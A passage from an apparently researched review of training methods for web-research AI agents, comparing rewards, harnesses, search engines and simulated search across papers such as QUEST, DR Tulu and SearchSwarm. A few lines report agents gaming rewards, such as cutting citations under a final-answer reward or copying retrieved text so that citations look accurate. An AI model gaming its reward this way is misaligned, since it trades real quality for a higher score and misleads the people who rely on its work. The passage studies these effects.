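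For reports, s is 1 when the score is 0.5 or more, meaning the report is at least as good as the reference. It falls by 0.25 for each band of 0.025 below that, and is 0 for any score under 0.425. A modest improvement from 0.42 to 0.50 therefore raises the reward from zero to the maximum. Xie and colleagues had first tried scoring each report on its own, but about half of the scores were near the maximum, so good and bad reports looked alike. They also tried a simple win, tie or loss against the reference, but the agent lost almost every time, which again left it nothing to learn from.

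The steep reward may explain why just 269 open-ended tasks were enough to have a substantial effect. The reward also follows DeepResearch Bench's criteria, so some of the open-ended gain could be specific to that style of grading.

The slight losses on HLE and GAIA are harder to interpret because they could easily be luck. This was one of the paper's smaller experiments, with only 130 questions from HLE and 103 from GAIA. If we treat the results of two versions as independent, the 95% interval for the difference between them is about ±12 points on HLE and ±11 on GAIA at QUEST-35B's level of accuracy. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model's expert reasoning may have weakened as it specialized in research and readable reports.

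Xie and colleagues also tried adding an exercise to the mid-training mix in which the model predicted search results. The exercise helped by itself, especially on tasks like BrowseComp that need a lot of searching, but combining it with the other mid-training exercises consistently made overall performance worse. They suspect that it overlapped with the exercise in condensing histories and gave the model conflicting signals.

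### Adding subjects one after another

Chen, Faria and colleagues varied the subject of DR Tulu 2's training tasks, starting with general web questions and continuing with science and finance. The model's average score kept rising as they added subjects, and it improved on benchmarks both inside and outside the subject being trained. Ai2 also reports that as few as 100 questions were enough to improve an agent on a new research task.

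This is more encouraging than the results for GLM's specialists, where training on one task did little for the other. But the experiments test different kinds of transfer. An agent can use the same cycle of searching, reading and checking for a finance question and a science question, even though the facts differ. Puzzles and reports differ in how far the agent has to search and in what it has to write at the end. Skills may well carry over more easily between subjects than between forms of task.

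We also don't know whether the variety of subjects caused the gains. Each new subject added more training, and more training on general web questions might have raised the scores too. There was no comparison with a copy of the model trained for the same extra time on web questions alone. Without one, the rising average shows that adding science and finance did no harm overall, but not that it helped more than extra training on web questions would have.

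DR-Tulu2-4B was trained on long searches in every subject. During training, it could make up to 150 tool calls per attempt and keep 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in view. Ai2 contrasts this with earlier open agents, which trained with 16,000 to 64,000 tokens and sometimes as few as 10 tool calls. If the model mainly learned to persist with a long search, we would expect training on science questions to help it with finance questions nearly as much as training on finance questions would.

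The stored pages that the agent searches during training also affect its results. Using the same training questions, Chen, Faria and colleagues got better results from a collection expanded with web pages chosen for those questions than from a fixed collection such as Wikipedia. Their science and finance stages changed both the questions and the stored pages, so they would have to change one at a time to learn which produces the gains outside the subject being trained.

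### What search training does to other abilities

The held-out tasks so far all involve research, but Tencent's Yuanbao team looked at mathematics, programming, science and logic. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) describes how the team trained Tencent's Hunyuan3 model for search and then tried to restore the other abilities that this training had damaged.

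The first experiment used RL on search tasks alone, based on real user queries. Scores rose on all five internal search tests, by an average of 21 points on a 100-point scale. On a test of questions that need several linked searches, the score rose from 50 to 83. But the model got worse on 15 of 18 general benchmarks. The average fall was 2.0 points, and the largest was 8.0 points, on the Chinese version of a mathematics competition.

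Many of these falls are small. The model lost 3.0 points on AIME25, for example, which is less than one of its 30 problems. The falls are more convincing together, because if each benchmark were equally likely to go up or down, at least 15 of 18 would fall only about 0.4% of the time. The chance is somewhat higher than that because the benchmarks aren't fully independent, since two of them appear in both English and Chinese. Even so, the result fits the dips on HLE and GAIA that Xie and colleagues saw after RL.

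An obvious remedy is to mix general problems back into the training. Chen, Liu and colleagues tried this in a second stage, with continued search practice and added problems in mathematics, programming, logic and science. They compared different ways of learning from the added problems. One was ordinary RL, with a reward for the final answer. Another was on-policy distillation, the "OPD" in the title, which uses a second model as a teacher. The student writes its own solution, and the teacher grades every token of it:

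grade = ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the student gave a word a 20% chance and the teacher would have given it 40%, the grade is +0.69, and training makes the word more likely. If the teacher would have given it 10%, the grade is −0.69. A solution of 1,000 tokens gets 1,000 grades, instead of the single reward it would get in ordinary RL. The student also gets feedback on its own mistakes, whereas in the imitation that Databricks' researchers tested, it copies the teacher's work.

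The team trained four expert teachers from the same base model, one for each subject. For comparison, they also tried a single teacher trained on all four. The table gives the changes from the original Hunyuan3.

| Training | Average change on 18 general benchmarks | Benchmarks below the original |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | −2.0 | 15 |
| Search and general problems, RL throughout | −2.1 | 12 |
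| Search and general problems, one general teacher | −1.4 | 12 |
| Search and general problems, four expert teachers | +2.0 | 4 |

Adding general problems to the mix did not help on average with ordinary RL, but with expert teachers the same kinds of problem took the model above its original level and left its search scores about as high as before. As in QUEST, the effect of a task depended heavily on how the model learned from it. Even a complete list of an agent's training tasks is therefore not enough to predict its profile.

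The comparison is not quite even, because the expert teachers needed four training runs of their own and the RL version had no equivalent. The general benchmarks are also not held out in the second stage, since the model practiced all four subjects. The science teacher's practice material includes GPQA, a set of expert science questions, and one of the 18 benchmarks is GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. Unless the team removed those questions, the rise from 73.2 to 76.6 on that benchmark may partly reflect familiar questions. This overlap doesn't affect the losses after search-only training, because the model had not yet practiced any of the general problems.

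## Whether training on short answers carries over to reports

When Databricks' researchers trained GLM 4.5 Air on puzzles, its biomedical reports barely improved. Developers disagree about whether this holds in general. *DR Tulu* argues that RL on short questions with checkable answers "does not extend to realistic long-form tasks", and Xie and colleagues make a similar argument about single-answer training data. *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict both. Its agent, also called SearchSwarm, was trained only on short-answer questions, yet it averages 64.2 on four open-ended benchmarks. Tongyi DeepResearch, the model it was built from, averages 50.0, and DR Tulu, which was trained on long answers, averages 65.6.

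This matters in practice because reports are slow to grade. Grading an answer with QUEST's rubric trees takes about four minutes on average and sometimes 30, while checking a name against a reference takes a moment. If agents could learn most of what a report requires from short questions, developers could do most of their training on those questions.

### Arguments on each side

Xie and colleagues object to both the data and the reward. An agent trained only to return a name gets no practice at combining sources that disagree or at arranging its findings for a reader. A right-or-wrong reward also gives every correct answer the same score, however well the agent checked it. If one attempt at the Salinger question takes the architect's name from a property advertisement and another confirms it in town records and a biography, both earn 1, so training does not favor the more careful attempt.

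Reports are hard to reward because there is rarely one reliable check of their quality. As *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) points out, a report can have good evidence but be poorly organized or handle contradictions badly. Xie and colleagues also tried training on pairs of better and worse reports, but saw no improvement. They suspect that small differences in rubric scores may not reflect real differences in quality.

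The argument for transfer is that both tasks depend on long searches. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) gives its agents the same tools for short answers and reports, but it attributes the difficulty of reports mainly to reconciling and organizing sources. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of 12 systems on everyday research tasks, systems that took more search steps tended to write better reports, with a rank correlation of 0.76. This doesn't prove that searching more improved the reports, because stronger models may both search more and write better.

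### How DR Tulu rewards long answers

DR Tulu's developers reward long answers using rubrics that change during training. Before training, their software searches the web for each practice question and gives the results to GPT-4.1, which writes an initial set of criteria. These stay in use throughout. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The agent makes several attempts at the question, searching each time.
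2. GPT-4.1 reads the attempts, including what each one found, and writes new criteria. Positive criteria reward useful content that the rubric does not yet cover. Negative criteria penalize bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate.
3. GPT-4.1-mini gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion.
4. RL makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely.
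5. The software drops any new criterion on which all attempts scored the same, ranks the others by standard deviation, and keeps a limited number from the top.

The rubric score for an answer is

S = (sum of weight × mark) / (sum of positive weights)

Suppose a rubric has positive criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1 and a copying penalty with a weight of −1. An answer that meets the first criterion, partly meets the second, misses the third and copies its sources scores (3 + 1 + 0 − 1) / 6 = 0.5. Separate rewards cover format, searching and citations.

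The last step removes criteria that can't tell good attempts from bad ones, such as naming a standard drug that every attempt names.

The developers tested how much each part of the method adds. They started from an early SFT version that averaged 54.7 on the four long-form benchmarks. After 500 steps of RL with one general rubric for all questions, the average was 54.8. Initial rubrics written from search results raised it to 56.7. In a longer comparison, updating the rubrics during training added up to 2 more points. The method also doesn't depend on a strong grader. After 1,000 steps, a version that used Qwen3-8B to both write and apply the rubrics averaged 58.3, versus 59.6 with the GPT models.

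### DR Tulu's scores at each stage

For SFT, the developers recorded 16,000 runs of GPT-5 working on a mixture of long-form and short-answer questions. For RL, they used only long-form questions, about 9,000 of them. The first four benchmarks in the table require long answers, and the last three require short ones.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B with search | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA (scientific literature) | 57.2 | 72.3 | 88.3 |
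| HealthBench (health) | 5.9 | 38.1 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA (research questions) | 46.3 | 68.5 | 75.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench (general reports) | 18.2 | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| Long-form average | 31.9 | 54.5 | 65.6 |
| SimpleQA (single facts) | 70.5 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| 2Wiki (facts from several sources) | 44.0 | 66.5 | 68.9 |
| WebWalkerQA (finding facts within websites) | 27.9 | 31.9 | 39.0 |
| Short-answer average | 47.5 | 58.0 | 61.3 |

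(*DR Tulu* gives the long-form average after SFT as 53.9, but the four scores average 54.5.)

RL on long answers added 11.1 points to the long-form average and 3.3 to the short-answer average, so the transfer ratio from long to short answers is 0.30. Most of the short-answer gain came from WebWalkerQA. The changes on SimpleQA and 2Wiki are small enough to be noise, given samples of 1,000 questions.

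The gain on short answers also came early. The short-answer average reached 62.4 after 1,000 steps of RL and was slightly lower in the final model, which its Hugging Face page identifies as the version from step 4,000. Between those steps, the long-form average rose from 59.6 to 65.6, so the later training on long answers improved only the long-form scores.

To test transfer in the other direction, the developers repeated SFT with one part of the mixture removed. Removing the long-form examples substantially lowered scores on all four long-form benchmarks. Removing the short-answer examples barely changed most long-form scores but lowered the 2Wiki score. Having less data probably didn't cause the long-form drop, because a random 5% of the full mixture was enough for large long-form gains. This is the developers' best evidence for their claim, but it shows only that short-answer examples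 can't replace long-form ones, not that they are useless for reports.

The developers also point to the weak long-form scores of agents trained mainly on short answers, but these scores vary widely. Search-R1 averages 14.9 and ASearcher 10.3, both with 7 billion parameters, while WebExplorer, with 8 billion, averages 44.4 and Tongyi DeepResearch averages 50.0. Differences between their base models could explain much of this range.

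### SearchSwarm's training and results

SearchSwarm's main agent splits a question into parts and sends them to subagents, which are fresh copies of the same model. Each subagent starts with only a written brief and searches on its own. It returns a report with citations, so the pages it read don't take up space in the main agent's context.

Lan and colleagues took questions from two public sets of short-answer problems and recorded models solving them in this harness. They kept the runs of the main agent and its subagents only if the main agent's final answer was correct. They then trained Tongyi DeepResearch on these runs using SFT, without RL. Its BrowseComp score rose from 43.4 to 68.1.

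Part of that gain comes from delegating to subagents. With subagents turned off and identical settings, SearchSwarm scored higher than Tongyi DeepResearch, by 52.0 to 43.5 on 200 BrowseComp questions and by 53.3 to 46.5 on BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese counterpart. The BrowseComp difference alone could be noise, but together the two results suggest that training improved the model as well as its use of subagents.

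The next table gives the scores on open-ended tasks. The last column leaves out ScholarQA, which *RubricEM* (2026) also omits from its long-form tests because the benchmark emphasizes precise academic citation.

| Agent | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average | Average without ScholarQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
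| SearchSwarm | 79.2 | 52.8 | 80.2 | 44.4 | 64.2 | 59.1 |
| DR Tulu | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 | 58.0 |

Lan and colleagues offer two explanations. Splitting a question and exploring several possibilities at once should help an agent cover a broad topic. Their harness also requires a full explanation with citations even when the answer is a single name, which gives the model practice writing longer text.

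### Rewarding the evidence behind a short answer

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) keeps short-answer questions but changes the reward. It uses a language model to break each question into single facts. The Salinger question has three: a person wrote *The Catcher in the Rye*, that person lived for decades in a certain house, and the architect designed that house.

A fact counts only if the agent's final response names the people and things involved, the cited pages support the fact, and a chain of supported facts connects it to the answer. Suppose an agent cites good sources for who wrote the novel and who designed the house, but none for Salinger living there. The fact about the architect counts, but the one about the novel doesn't, because no supported fact connects Salinger to the house.

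The reward is

R = 0.7c + 0.3c × (e / e_best)

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, e is the share of facts that count, and e_best is the highest such share among all attempts at the question. If the best attempt establishes all three facts, a correct answer with only one of them earns 0.8. A wrong answer earns nothing.

Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, first with SFT on 832 runs by GLM-4.6 and then with RL on 2,234 questions. They compared three rewards. The first depends only on the final answer, the second also gives wrong attempts partial credit for finding the right intermediate names, and the third is their citation reward. The table shows scores on DeepResearch Bench, with the change from the SFT score in brackets.

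| Training | 4 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL, final answer only | 34.8 (+1.0) | 39.3 (+1.8) |
| RL, partial credit for names | 36.6 (+2.8) | 36.1 (−1.4) |
| RL, citation reward | 37.5 (+3.7) | 42.0 (+4.5) |

With the citation reward, the larger model gained 7.0 points on insight and 5.5 on comprehensiveness, but only 1.7 on instruction following. We would expect roughly this pattern if better evidence were improving the reports.

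The final-answer reward encouraged shortcuts. On BrowseComp questions that all the 30-billion-parameter agents solved, it reduced the average number of cited pages from 3.8 to 3.5 and the average number of facts that passed all three checks from 4.5 to 4.0, out of about 10. The citation reward raised these averages to 4.3 pages and 5.2 facts. This supports Xie and colleagues' objection to right-or-wrong rewards, although the agent trained with one still wrote slightly better reports than it did before that training.

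### Do the results conflict?

Part of the disagreement is about wording. Developers can't apply a right-or-wrong reward directly to a report, because a report has no single right answer to check, and SearchSwarm's result doesn't contradict that. It is still unclear how much the skills learned from short answers improve reports.

SearchSwarm's 14.2-point gain is probably not a fair measure of whether training on short answers carries over to reports. All four of Tongyi DeepResearch's scores match those published by DR Tulu's developers to the decimal, so Lan and colleagues appear to have reused them instead of running the model in their own harness. They also tested SearchSwarm on samples of 200 questions from HealthBench and ResearchQA. The harness alone can change scores by more than 14.2 points. When DR Tulu's developers ran another agent, WebThinker, in its report-writing mode, its average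 rose from 28.9 to 50.2 with no further training.

Lan and colleagues tried Tongyi DeepResearch in their harness. The model never called a subagent, so they treated its scores as unchanged. But their prompt also requires a full explanation with citations, and a model could follow that instruction without calling a subagent.

Citations on ScholarQA account for much of the gain. None of the earlier open agents that *DR Tulu* tested produced citations, so they all scored zero on the two of ScholarQA's four measures that cover citations. The other two cover the content of the answer. If the total is a simple average of the four, which fits the gains that *DR Tulu* reports on each measure, an agent without citations can't score above 50. Tongyi DeepResearch's 46.5 would then mean an average of 93 on content, and perfect content would add only 3.5 points to its total. At least 29 of SearchSwarm's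 32.7-point gain on ScholarQA would therefore have to come from citations. Those 29 points would add about 7 points to the average over four benchmarks, which is half of the 14.2-point gain.

By the same calculation, citations on ScholarQA would explain at least 9.6 points of DR Tulu's 15.6-point lead over Tongyi DeepResearch. Citing sources is part of writing a good report, but an agent that leaves out citations may only need to be told to include them.

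Some of the remaining gain could come from length or formatting. Lan and colleagues don't report how long the answers were, and judge models may prefer longer ones. In *LifeSearch*, report length has a rank correlation of 0.60 with the score, though one system averaged 12,089 characters and scored 43.1%, while another averaged 9,959 and scored 49.7%. Length can also change during training. In *O-Researcher* (2026), a team at the phone maker OPPO describes an agent that also splits tasks and writes a report on each part. The team trained this agent on open-ended questions, however, and its responses grew steadily longer during RL.

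#### What SearchSwarm practiced

SearchSwarm's training questions have short answers, but the recorded runs contain a lot of report writing. Lan and colleagues print one example, a question about an unnamed Australian motorway. The main agent sent out three subagents, then two more to check two clues that were still unverified. One subagent returned a report with headings, a comparison table and more than a dozen references. The final answer was just the name of the motorway, but the explanation before it went through the clues one by one, rejected four alternatives and listed 16 sources.

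A model that imitates these runs practices organizing evidence for a reader, even though the developers only checked whether the answers were correct. SearchSwarm therefore suggests that developers can use short-answer questions to give models useful writing practice, but it is weak evidence that training on searches for short answers is enough by itself to improve reports.

Tongyi DeepResearch could also write passable reports before this training. *DR Tulu* describes the agent's training as aimed primarily at short answers, but the general model it was built on had presumably learned to write long text. Lan and colleagues repeated their training on a Qwen3 model that had no specialized search training. It scored 66.5 on 200 BrowseComp questions, but they report no open-ended results for it. Zhang and colleagues' larger agent starts from the same Qwen3 model, so its gains at least don't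 depend on Tongyi's earlier training.

DeepResearch Bench allows the closest comparison, because all these agents have scores on it and its quality score doesn't check citations. RL that rewarded only the final answer added 1.0 and 1.8 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The two methods that made agents set out their evidence added between 3.7 and 4.5 points, including SearchSwarm's 3.8. DR Tulu gained 6.4 points from RL on long answers, after a much larger gain from SFT on its mixed data. These differences are small for a benchmark of 100 tasks, and the agents started from different levels. Still, the results suggest that short-answer training helps a little with reports, and helps more if the agent has to explain and cite its answer.

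### Separating search from writing

Reports could improve because an agent finds better evidence or because it uses the same evidence better, and the two don't always go together. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of expert reports, found that reasoning models without web search scored higher on report quality than those with it when the scores for information were excluded.

Testers could separate the two skills by having one model search and another write. In *FS-Researcher* (2026), one agent already builds a store of evidence, and a second writes the report from it without web access. *AgentDisCo* (2026) also has a separate writer, but it improves only the search queries and leaves improving the writer to future work.

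The experiment would start with the Qwen3 model that Lan and colleagues used and a copy trained on SearchSwarm's data. Each model would collect evidence for the same report tasks. Each would then write one report from its own evidence and one from the other's, with the same length limit and citation format. The average scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Model that searches | Original model writes | Trained model writes |
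|---|---|---|
| Original | 38 | 41 |
| Trained | 40 | 43 |

Here, training improved searching by 2 points and writing by 3. If only the rows differed, the search skill alone would have carried over.

We could train another copy of the model on the same runs, with the long explanations and subagent reports cut down to bare findings. If its writing no longer improved, we would know that the improvement had come from the explanations rather than from the searching. Training one more copy on a similar amount of text from report tasks would show how much better it is to practice writing reports directly.

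The number of tasks needed depends on how much the score differences vary from task to task. If their standard deviation were 15 points, about 110 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point effect, and about 440 would give the same chance of detecting a 2-point effect. Testers should also run each model on the whole job, both searching and writing, because an agent often finds a gap in its evidence while writing and goes back to search. It can't do that in a test with a fixed store of evidence.

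## How tools, search engines and agent software change the scores

SearchSwarm improved partly because its software lets the model call subagents, so its scores don't measure the model alone. Every agent's scores depend partly on its software. With the same weights, QUEST-35B answers 45.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly using one method of handling its history and 64.6% using another. That 19.1-point difference is about as large as the gap between the best and worst open-weight agents that Xie and colleagues compared on BrowseComp (45.5 and 26.3).

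A score measures a model together with its harness. If different agents' harnesses suit different benchmarks, the agents' scores will be uneven across benchmarks even if training data has no effect.

### Condensing or discarding the history

QUEST's harness condenses a long history in four steps:

1. The agent searches and reads until its working text passes a set length, which was 16,000 tokens during training.
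2. The software sends the history to GPT-5-mini, including the queries, the results, the agent's reasoning and any notes from an earlier round.
3. GPT-5-mini updates the notes. Besides the trusted, untrusted and uncertain claims, the notes list the queries the agent has run and the pages it has visited.
4. The agent resumes with the question and the notes. It has instructions not to repeat anything on the lists unless the notes are too thin to answer the question.

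GPT-5-mini can move a claim from one heading to another when new evidence comes in, but it can delete only exact duplicates.

A much simpler alternative, known as discard-all, deletes all the working text when it reaches the limit, and the agent starts again from the question. Xie and colleagues object that this throws away good work. For example, an agent that had already confirmed where Salinger lived would have to find the town again. Yet in their tests, discard-all raised QUEST-35B's score by 19.1 points on BrowseComp and by 8.5 on BrowseComp-Plus.

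Discarding the accumulated text may help because it gives the agent several independent attempts. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle before its context window fills up, and can tell when it hasn't solved it. With three independent attempts, its chance of success is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. Carrying notes from one attempt to the next makes the attempts depend on each other. If GPT-5-mini wrongly lists a town as trusted in the notes, the agent may look for houses in that town every time it resumes.

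This explanation applies best to puzzles, where the agent can check a candidate against the clues and knows when to keep looking. Discarding should work badly for the table of 533 Taylor Swift concerts, because the agent would lose the rows it had already collected. Xie and colleagues give discard-all scores only for BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, so we can't check this prediction. Some of the gain could also come from more searching, if the discard-all runs had a higher limit on text or steps. A fair test would allow each method the same number of searches.

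QUEST-35B's training used condensing throughout, so the model did better with a method it had not practiced. Unfamiliar software isn't always a handicap.

QUEST-35B's ranking against closed systems also depends on whether it condenses or discards its history. On BrowseComp, OpenAI's research agent scores 51.5, Gemini 3 Pro 59.2, GPT-5 59.9 and Claude Opus 4.5 67.8. QUEST-35B scores below all four when it condenses its history, and above all but Claude Opus 4.5 when it discards it. Xie and colleagues use the higher score in their main comparison because, they say, developers of other systems also discard history. That is reasonable for comparing whole systems, but the higher score is weak evidence that QUEST's training data made the model better at finding facts.

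### Other models inside the agent

GPT-5-mini, a closed model, also reads web pages for QUEST-35B, so almost everything the agent learns from a page comes through it. During RL, the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 took over about 3% of the time, when the software reached its limit on requests to GPT-5-mini. Xie and colleagues found that training was unstable without this backup. The backup shows that an open model can fill in occasionally, but not how QUEST-35B would score if an open model did all the reading and condensing.

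A tester could measure how much GPT-5-mini affects the scores by replacing it and changing nothing else. The effect could be large, as it was when Databricks' researchers gave GLM 4.5 Air a better note-taker. One possible replacement is QUEST-35B itself, since its mid-training included both jobs. The experiment also matters for long-term testing, because if OpenAI withdraws GPT-5-mini, nobody will be able to rerun the published agent exactly, even with the weights.

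A harness can also make training look more effective than it was. Xie and colleagues could not reproduce the Qwen team's published scores, so they measured QUEST's gains against the base model in QUEST's own harness. This keeps the software the same before and after training, but some of the gain may come from learning the software's conventions. For example, to run Python in this harness, a model has to send a request with no arguments and put the code after it, between special markers. A model that puts the code in the request itself may get an error. Training that taught only this format could raise scores without making the model better at research.

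### The same model in two harnesses

Ai2's model information page, *DR Tulu SFT 8B*, lists scores for Qwen3-8B without DR Tulu's training in two setups. The first is labeled "naive RAG" (retrieval-augmented generation). In the simplest form of RAG, the software searches once and gives the model the results along with the question. The second setup is DR Tulu's own search pipeline, in which the model decides what to search for and which pages to open.

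| Benchmark | Naive RAG | DR Tulu's pipeline | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA | 40.4 | 57.2 | +16.8 |
| HealthBench | 16.5 | 5.9 | −10.6 |
| ResearchQA | 56.1 | 46.3 | −9.8 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 33.3 | 18.2 | −15.1 |
| SimpleQA | 52.6 | 70.5 | +17.9 |
| 2Wiki | 18.9 | 44.0 | +25.1 |
| WebWalkerQA | 8.8 | 27.9 | +19.1 |

The pipeline raised Qwen3-8B's average on the three short-answer benchmarks by 20.7 points and lowered its average on the four long-form ones by 4.7. With naive RAG, the model averaged higher on the long-form benchmarks than on the short-answer ones. Someone who saw only the pipeline scores could wrongly conclude that the model was good at facts and bad at reports, and look for the cause in its training data. The untrained model may have had trouble managing several rounds of search and still writing a full report.

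The apparent gain from DR Tulu's training also depends on the baseline. Its DeepResearch Bench score of 45.4 is 27.2 points above Qwen3-8B in the same pipeline, but only 12.1 above Qwen3-8B with naive RAG. The first difference measures what training added within the pipeline, while the second is closer to what a user would gain by switching from a simple setup to the finished agent. On short-answer questions, the pipeline added 20.7 points, more than the 13.8 that training later added.

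### Ten searches or 134

Huang and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 24 DRBench Pro tasks in two harnesses. Their local framework searches a stored copy of Wikipedia. They connected the other harness, LangChain's open-source Open Deep Research, to the live web through the search service Tavily.

| Average per task | Local framework | Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Overall coverage | 45.4 | 57.1 |
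| Breadth | 45.5 | 52.0 |
| Depth | 46.5 | 63.3 |
| Successful searches | 9.9 | 133.7 |
| Words in report | 1,437 | 7,130 |

The 11.7-point gain in overall coverage would move the model from tenth to second among the original 16 systems on these tasks, just behind Claude Opus 5 at 58.7. Despite the small sample, the gain is unlikely to be luck. It would be statistically indistinguishable from zero only if the per-task difference between the harnesses had a standard deviation above about 28 points.

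The cause of the gain is much less clear, because the harnesses differ in their sources, number of searches and report length. Length matters on this benchmark because each extra fact may satisfy another criterion. In a separate test on 24 tasks, Huang and colleagues asked for reports of about 1,200 words. Qwen3.8 Max's reports shrank by nearly half, and its coverage fell from 49.1 to 43.3. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 5.0 points although its reports became only 15% shorter, so the instruction itself may have changed how the model wrote.

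Huang and colleagues also scored the material that each model retrieved in the local framework before writing, which lets us estimate how much a longer report could have helped. If DeepSeek V4 Flash's reports had included everything it retrieved, they would have scored 5.0 points higher on breadth and 10.6 higher on depth. Open Deep Research raised breadth by 6.5 points and depth by 16.8, so fuller reports could explain a good part of the gain, but probably not all of it. The estimate is rough because the two tests used different samples of tasks.

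Retrieving more pages doesn't always improve a report's coverage. For one task, a cultural history of the American restaurant chain Horn & Hardart, GLM 5.2 retrieved 112 Wikipedia pages and DeepSeek V4 Flash retrieved 43, both in the local framework. GLM wrote the longer report but covered 29.2% of the subject, compared with 45.5% for DeepSeek.

Qwen3.8 Max did worse with web search than with stored Wikipedia, losing 15.5 points of breadth and 6.3 of depth, so the live web doesn't explain the gain by itself either. Its reports were about a third longer with web search, so length can't explain the loss. A new harness therefore mainly increased depth for one model and mainly reduced breadth for another. To learn which part of a harness is responsible, testers would have to vary the source, the number of searches and the report length separately.

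### Tools that were missing from the test

BrowseComp-Plus offers only a search tool, which Xie and colleagues blame for the drop in QUEST's score there after SFT. A missing tool can do more harm than wasting a step, because the agent may have planned its searches around that tool. An agent that expects to read the full page may search broadly and plan to pick out the details later. If it can't open the page, it needs narrower queries that bring the relevant passage into the search results. Counting failed requests would show how often the agent tries to use missing tools, but not whether it has adapted its searches.

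A tester could separate the effect of the missing tools from that of the fixed document collection by adding a page reader that opens only documents in the collection. This would bring the tools closer to those in QUEST's training while keeping the documents the same. If the loss from SFT disappeared, the missing page reader would be the likely cause. Otherwise, the collection or its search engine would be a more likely cause.

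The single-tool tests in *KARL* avoid this problem, but they can't measure how well an agent chooses between searching again, opening a page and running a calculation.

### Separating the search engine from the agent

When an agent gives a wrong answer on the live web, a tester often can't tell whether the agent searched badly, the search engine ranked the right page too low, or the page no longer existed. BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection of documents, so a tester can change either the agent or the search engine while keeping everything else the same.

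GPT-5 answers 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25, a search engine that matches words, and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which matches meanings. It also makes fewer searches with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Because the questions, documents and model are the same, the 14.2-point difference comes from the search engine and from how GPT-5 responds to its results. *KARL* tests GPT-5 with the same embedding model in a different harness, from Databricks, and reports a score of 68.3 on a sample of 230 questions. Changing the search engine therefore mattered far more than changing the harness, though the harness comparison is less exact.

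Knowing the evidence documents also lets a tester split a score into two parts:

accuracy = f × a + (1 − f) × b

where f is the share of questions for which the agent finds all the evidence, a is its accuracy on those questions, and b is its accuracy on the rest. Suppose an agent finds the evidence for 60% of questions and answers 80% of those correctly, along with 10% of the others. Its score is 52%. A better search engine that raised f to 75% would bring the score to 62.5%. Better reasoning that raised a to 90% would bring it to 58%. Both changes improve the score, but f and a show which one happened.

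Published BrowseComp-Plus scores can be misleading if the search engine isn't reported. Ai2 tested DR-Tulu2-4B with BM25, which matches keywords. If Xie and colleagues tested QUEST-35B with a search engine that matches meanings, that difference could account for all of QUEST-35B's 7.9-point lead over DR-Tulu2-4B.

### Training on the live web or in a simulation

Developers have a strong reason to avoid live search during RL because it is slow and expensive. Ai2 reports that one attempt at a research task often involves more than 100 searches, and a training run can generate about 10 million. Search companies also limit how many requests a customer can send, so adding processors eventually stops making training faster. When Ai2 used stored pages instead, its search costs fell from $4,548 to $17.52, and the average wait for search results during an attempt fell from 186 seconds to 0.8 seconds.

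An agent trained on stored pages may learn to search those pages in particular and do worse on the live web. Chen, Faria and colleagues tested this by training one copy of a model on stored pages and another on the live web, then testing both on the live web.

| Training | Accuracy on the live web |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Live search | 35.4 |
| Simulated search | 38.2 |

Training in simulation added 10.7 points and live training added 7.9. Chen, Faria and colleagues conclude that there is no gap between simulation and reality, which is a more cautious claim than saying simulation is better. The 2.8-point difference could be noise, since results can vary between training runs. It could also come from outages and failed requests during live training, which can make a good search look bad.

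However, Chen, Faria and colleagues note that earlier agents trained on stored collections often did worse than those trained with live search, and that other researchers had measured a gap. The results may differ because developers choose the pages for their collections in different ways. Some use Wikipedia or a general sample of web pages. OpenResearcher's collection has about 15 million documents, still a tiny part of the web. The DR Tulu 2 team instead chose pages to suit its training questions.

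When an agent trains on a general collection that lacks a page it needs, it may run a sensible query, find nothing and fail the task. RL then makes that query less likely in future, even though it would have worked on the real web. Targeted pages make such failures less likely, which may be why the DR Tulu 2 team got better results with them than with a fixed collection.

Training with a weaker simulated search engine made the agent more persistent and more accurate on the live web than training with a stronger one. This may be because an agent that often finds the right page on its first try gets little practice at rephrasing failed queries.

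#### Does offline training produce offline specialists?

OpenResearcher, which trained offline, scores 28.5 points higher on BrowseComp-Plus than on BrowseComp, but offline training alone doesn't seem to produce such a large difference. DR-Tulu2-4B also trained entirely on stored pages, and it scores only 8.5 points higher on BrowseComp-Plus. The difference is larger for two models that trained with web search, at 11.2 points for QUEST-30B and 15.5 for QUEST-35B.

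But DR-Tulu2-4B was tested on BrowseComp-Plus with BM25, a search engine that matches keywords. If one that matches meanings helped it as much as it helps GPT-5, its offline advantage would be 22.7 points, much closer to OpenResearcher's. We would have to test both agents with the same search engine to know whether OpenResearcher's advantage is unusual.

Training with live search can also be partly simulated. QUEST and DR Tulu both trained partly on stored results instead of the web as it was at that moment. During QUEST's training, the software stored every search result and web page. It returned stored results when the agent repeated a query or made a new one close in meaning to an old one. Xie and colleagues did this to save money and time, but an agent might rephrase a query and get exactly the same results, which gives it less reason to learn careful wording. *DR Tulu* also describes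 software that stores and reuses results.

### Testing models and harnesses in every combination

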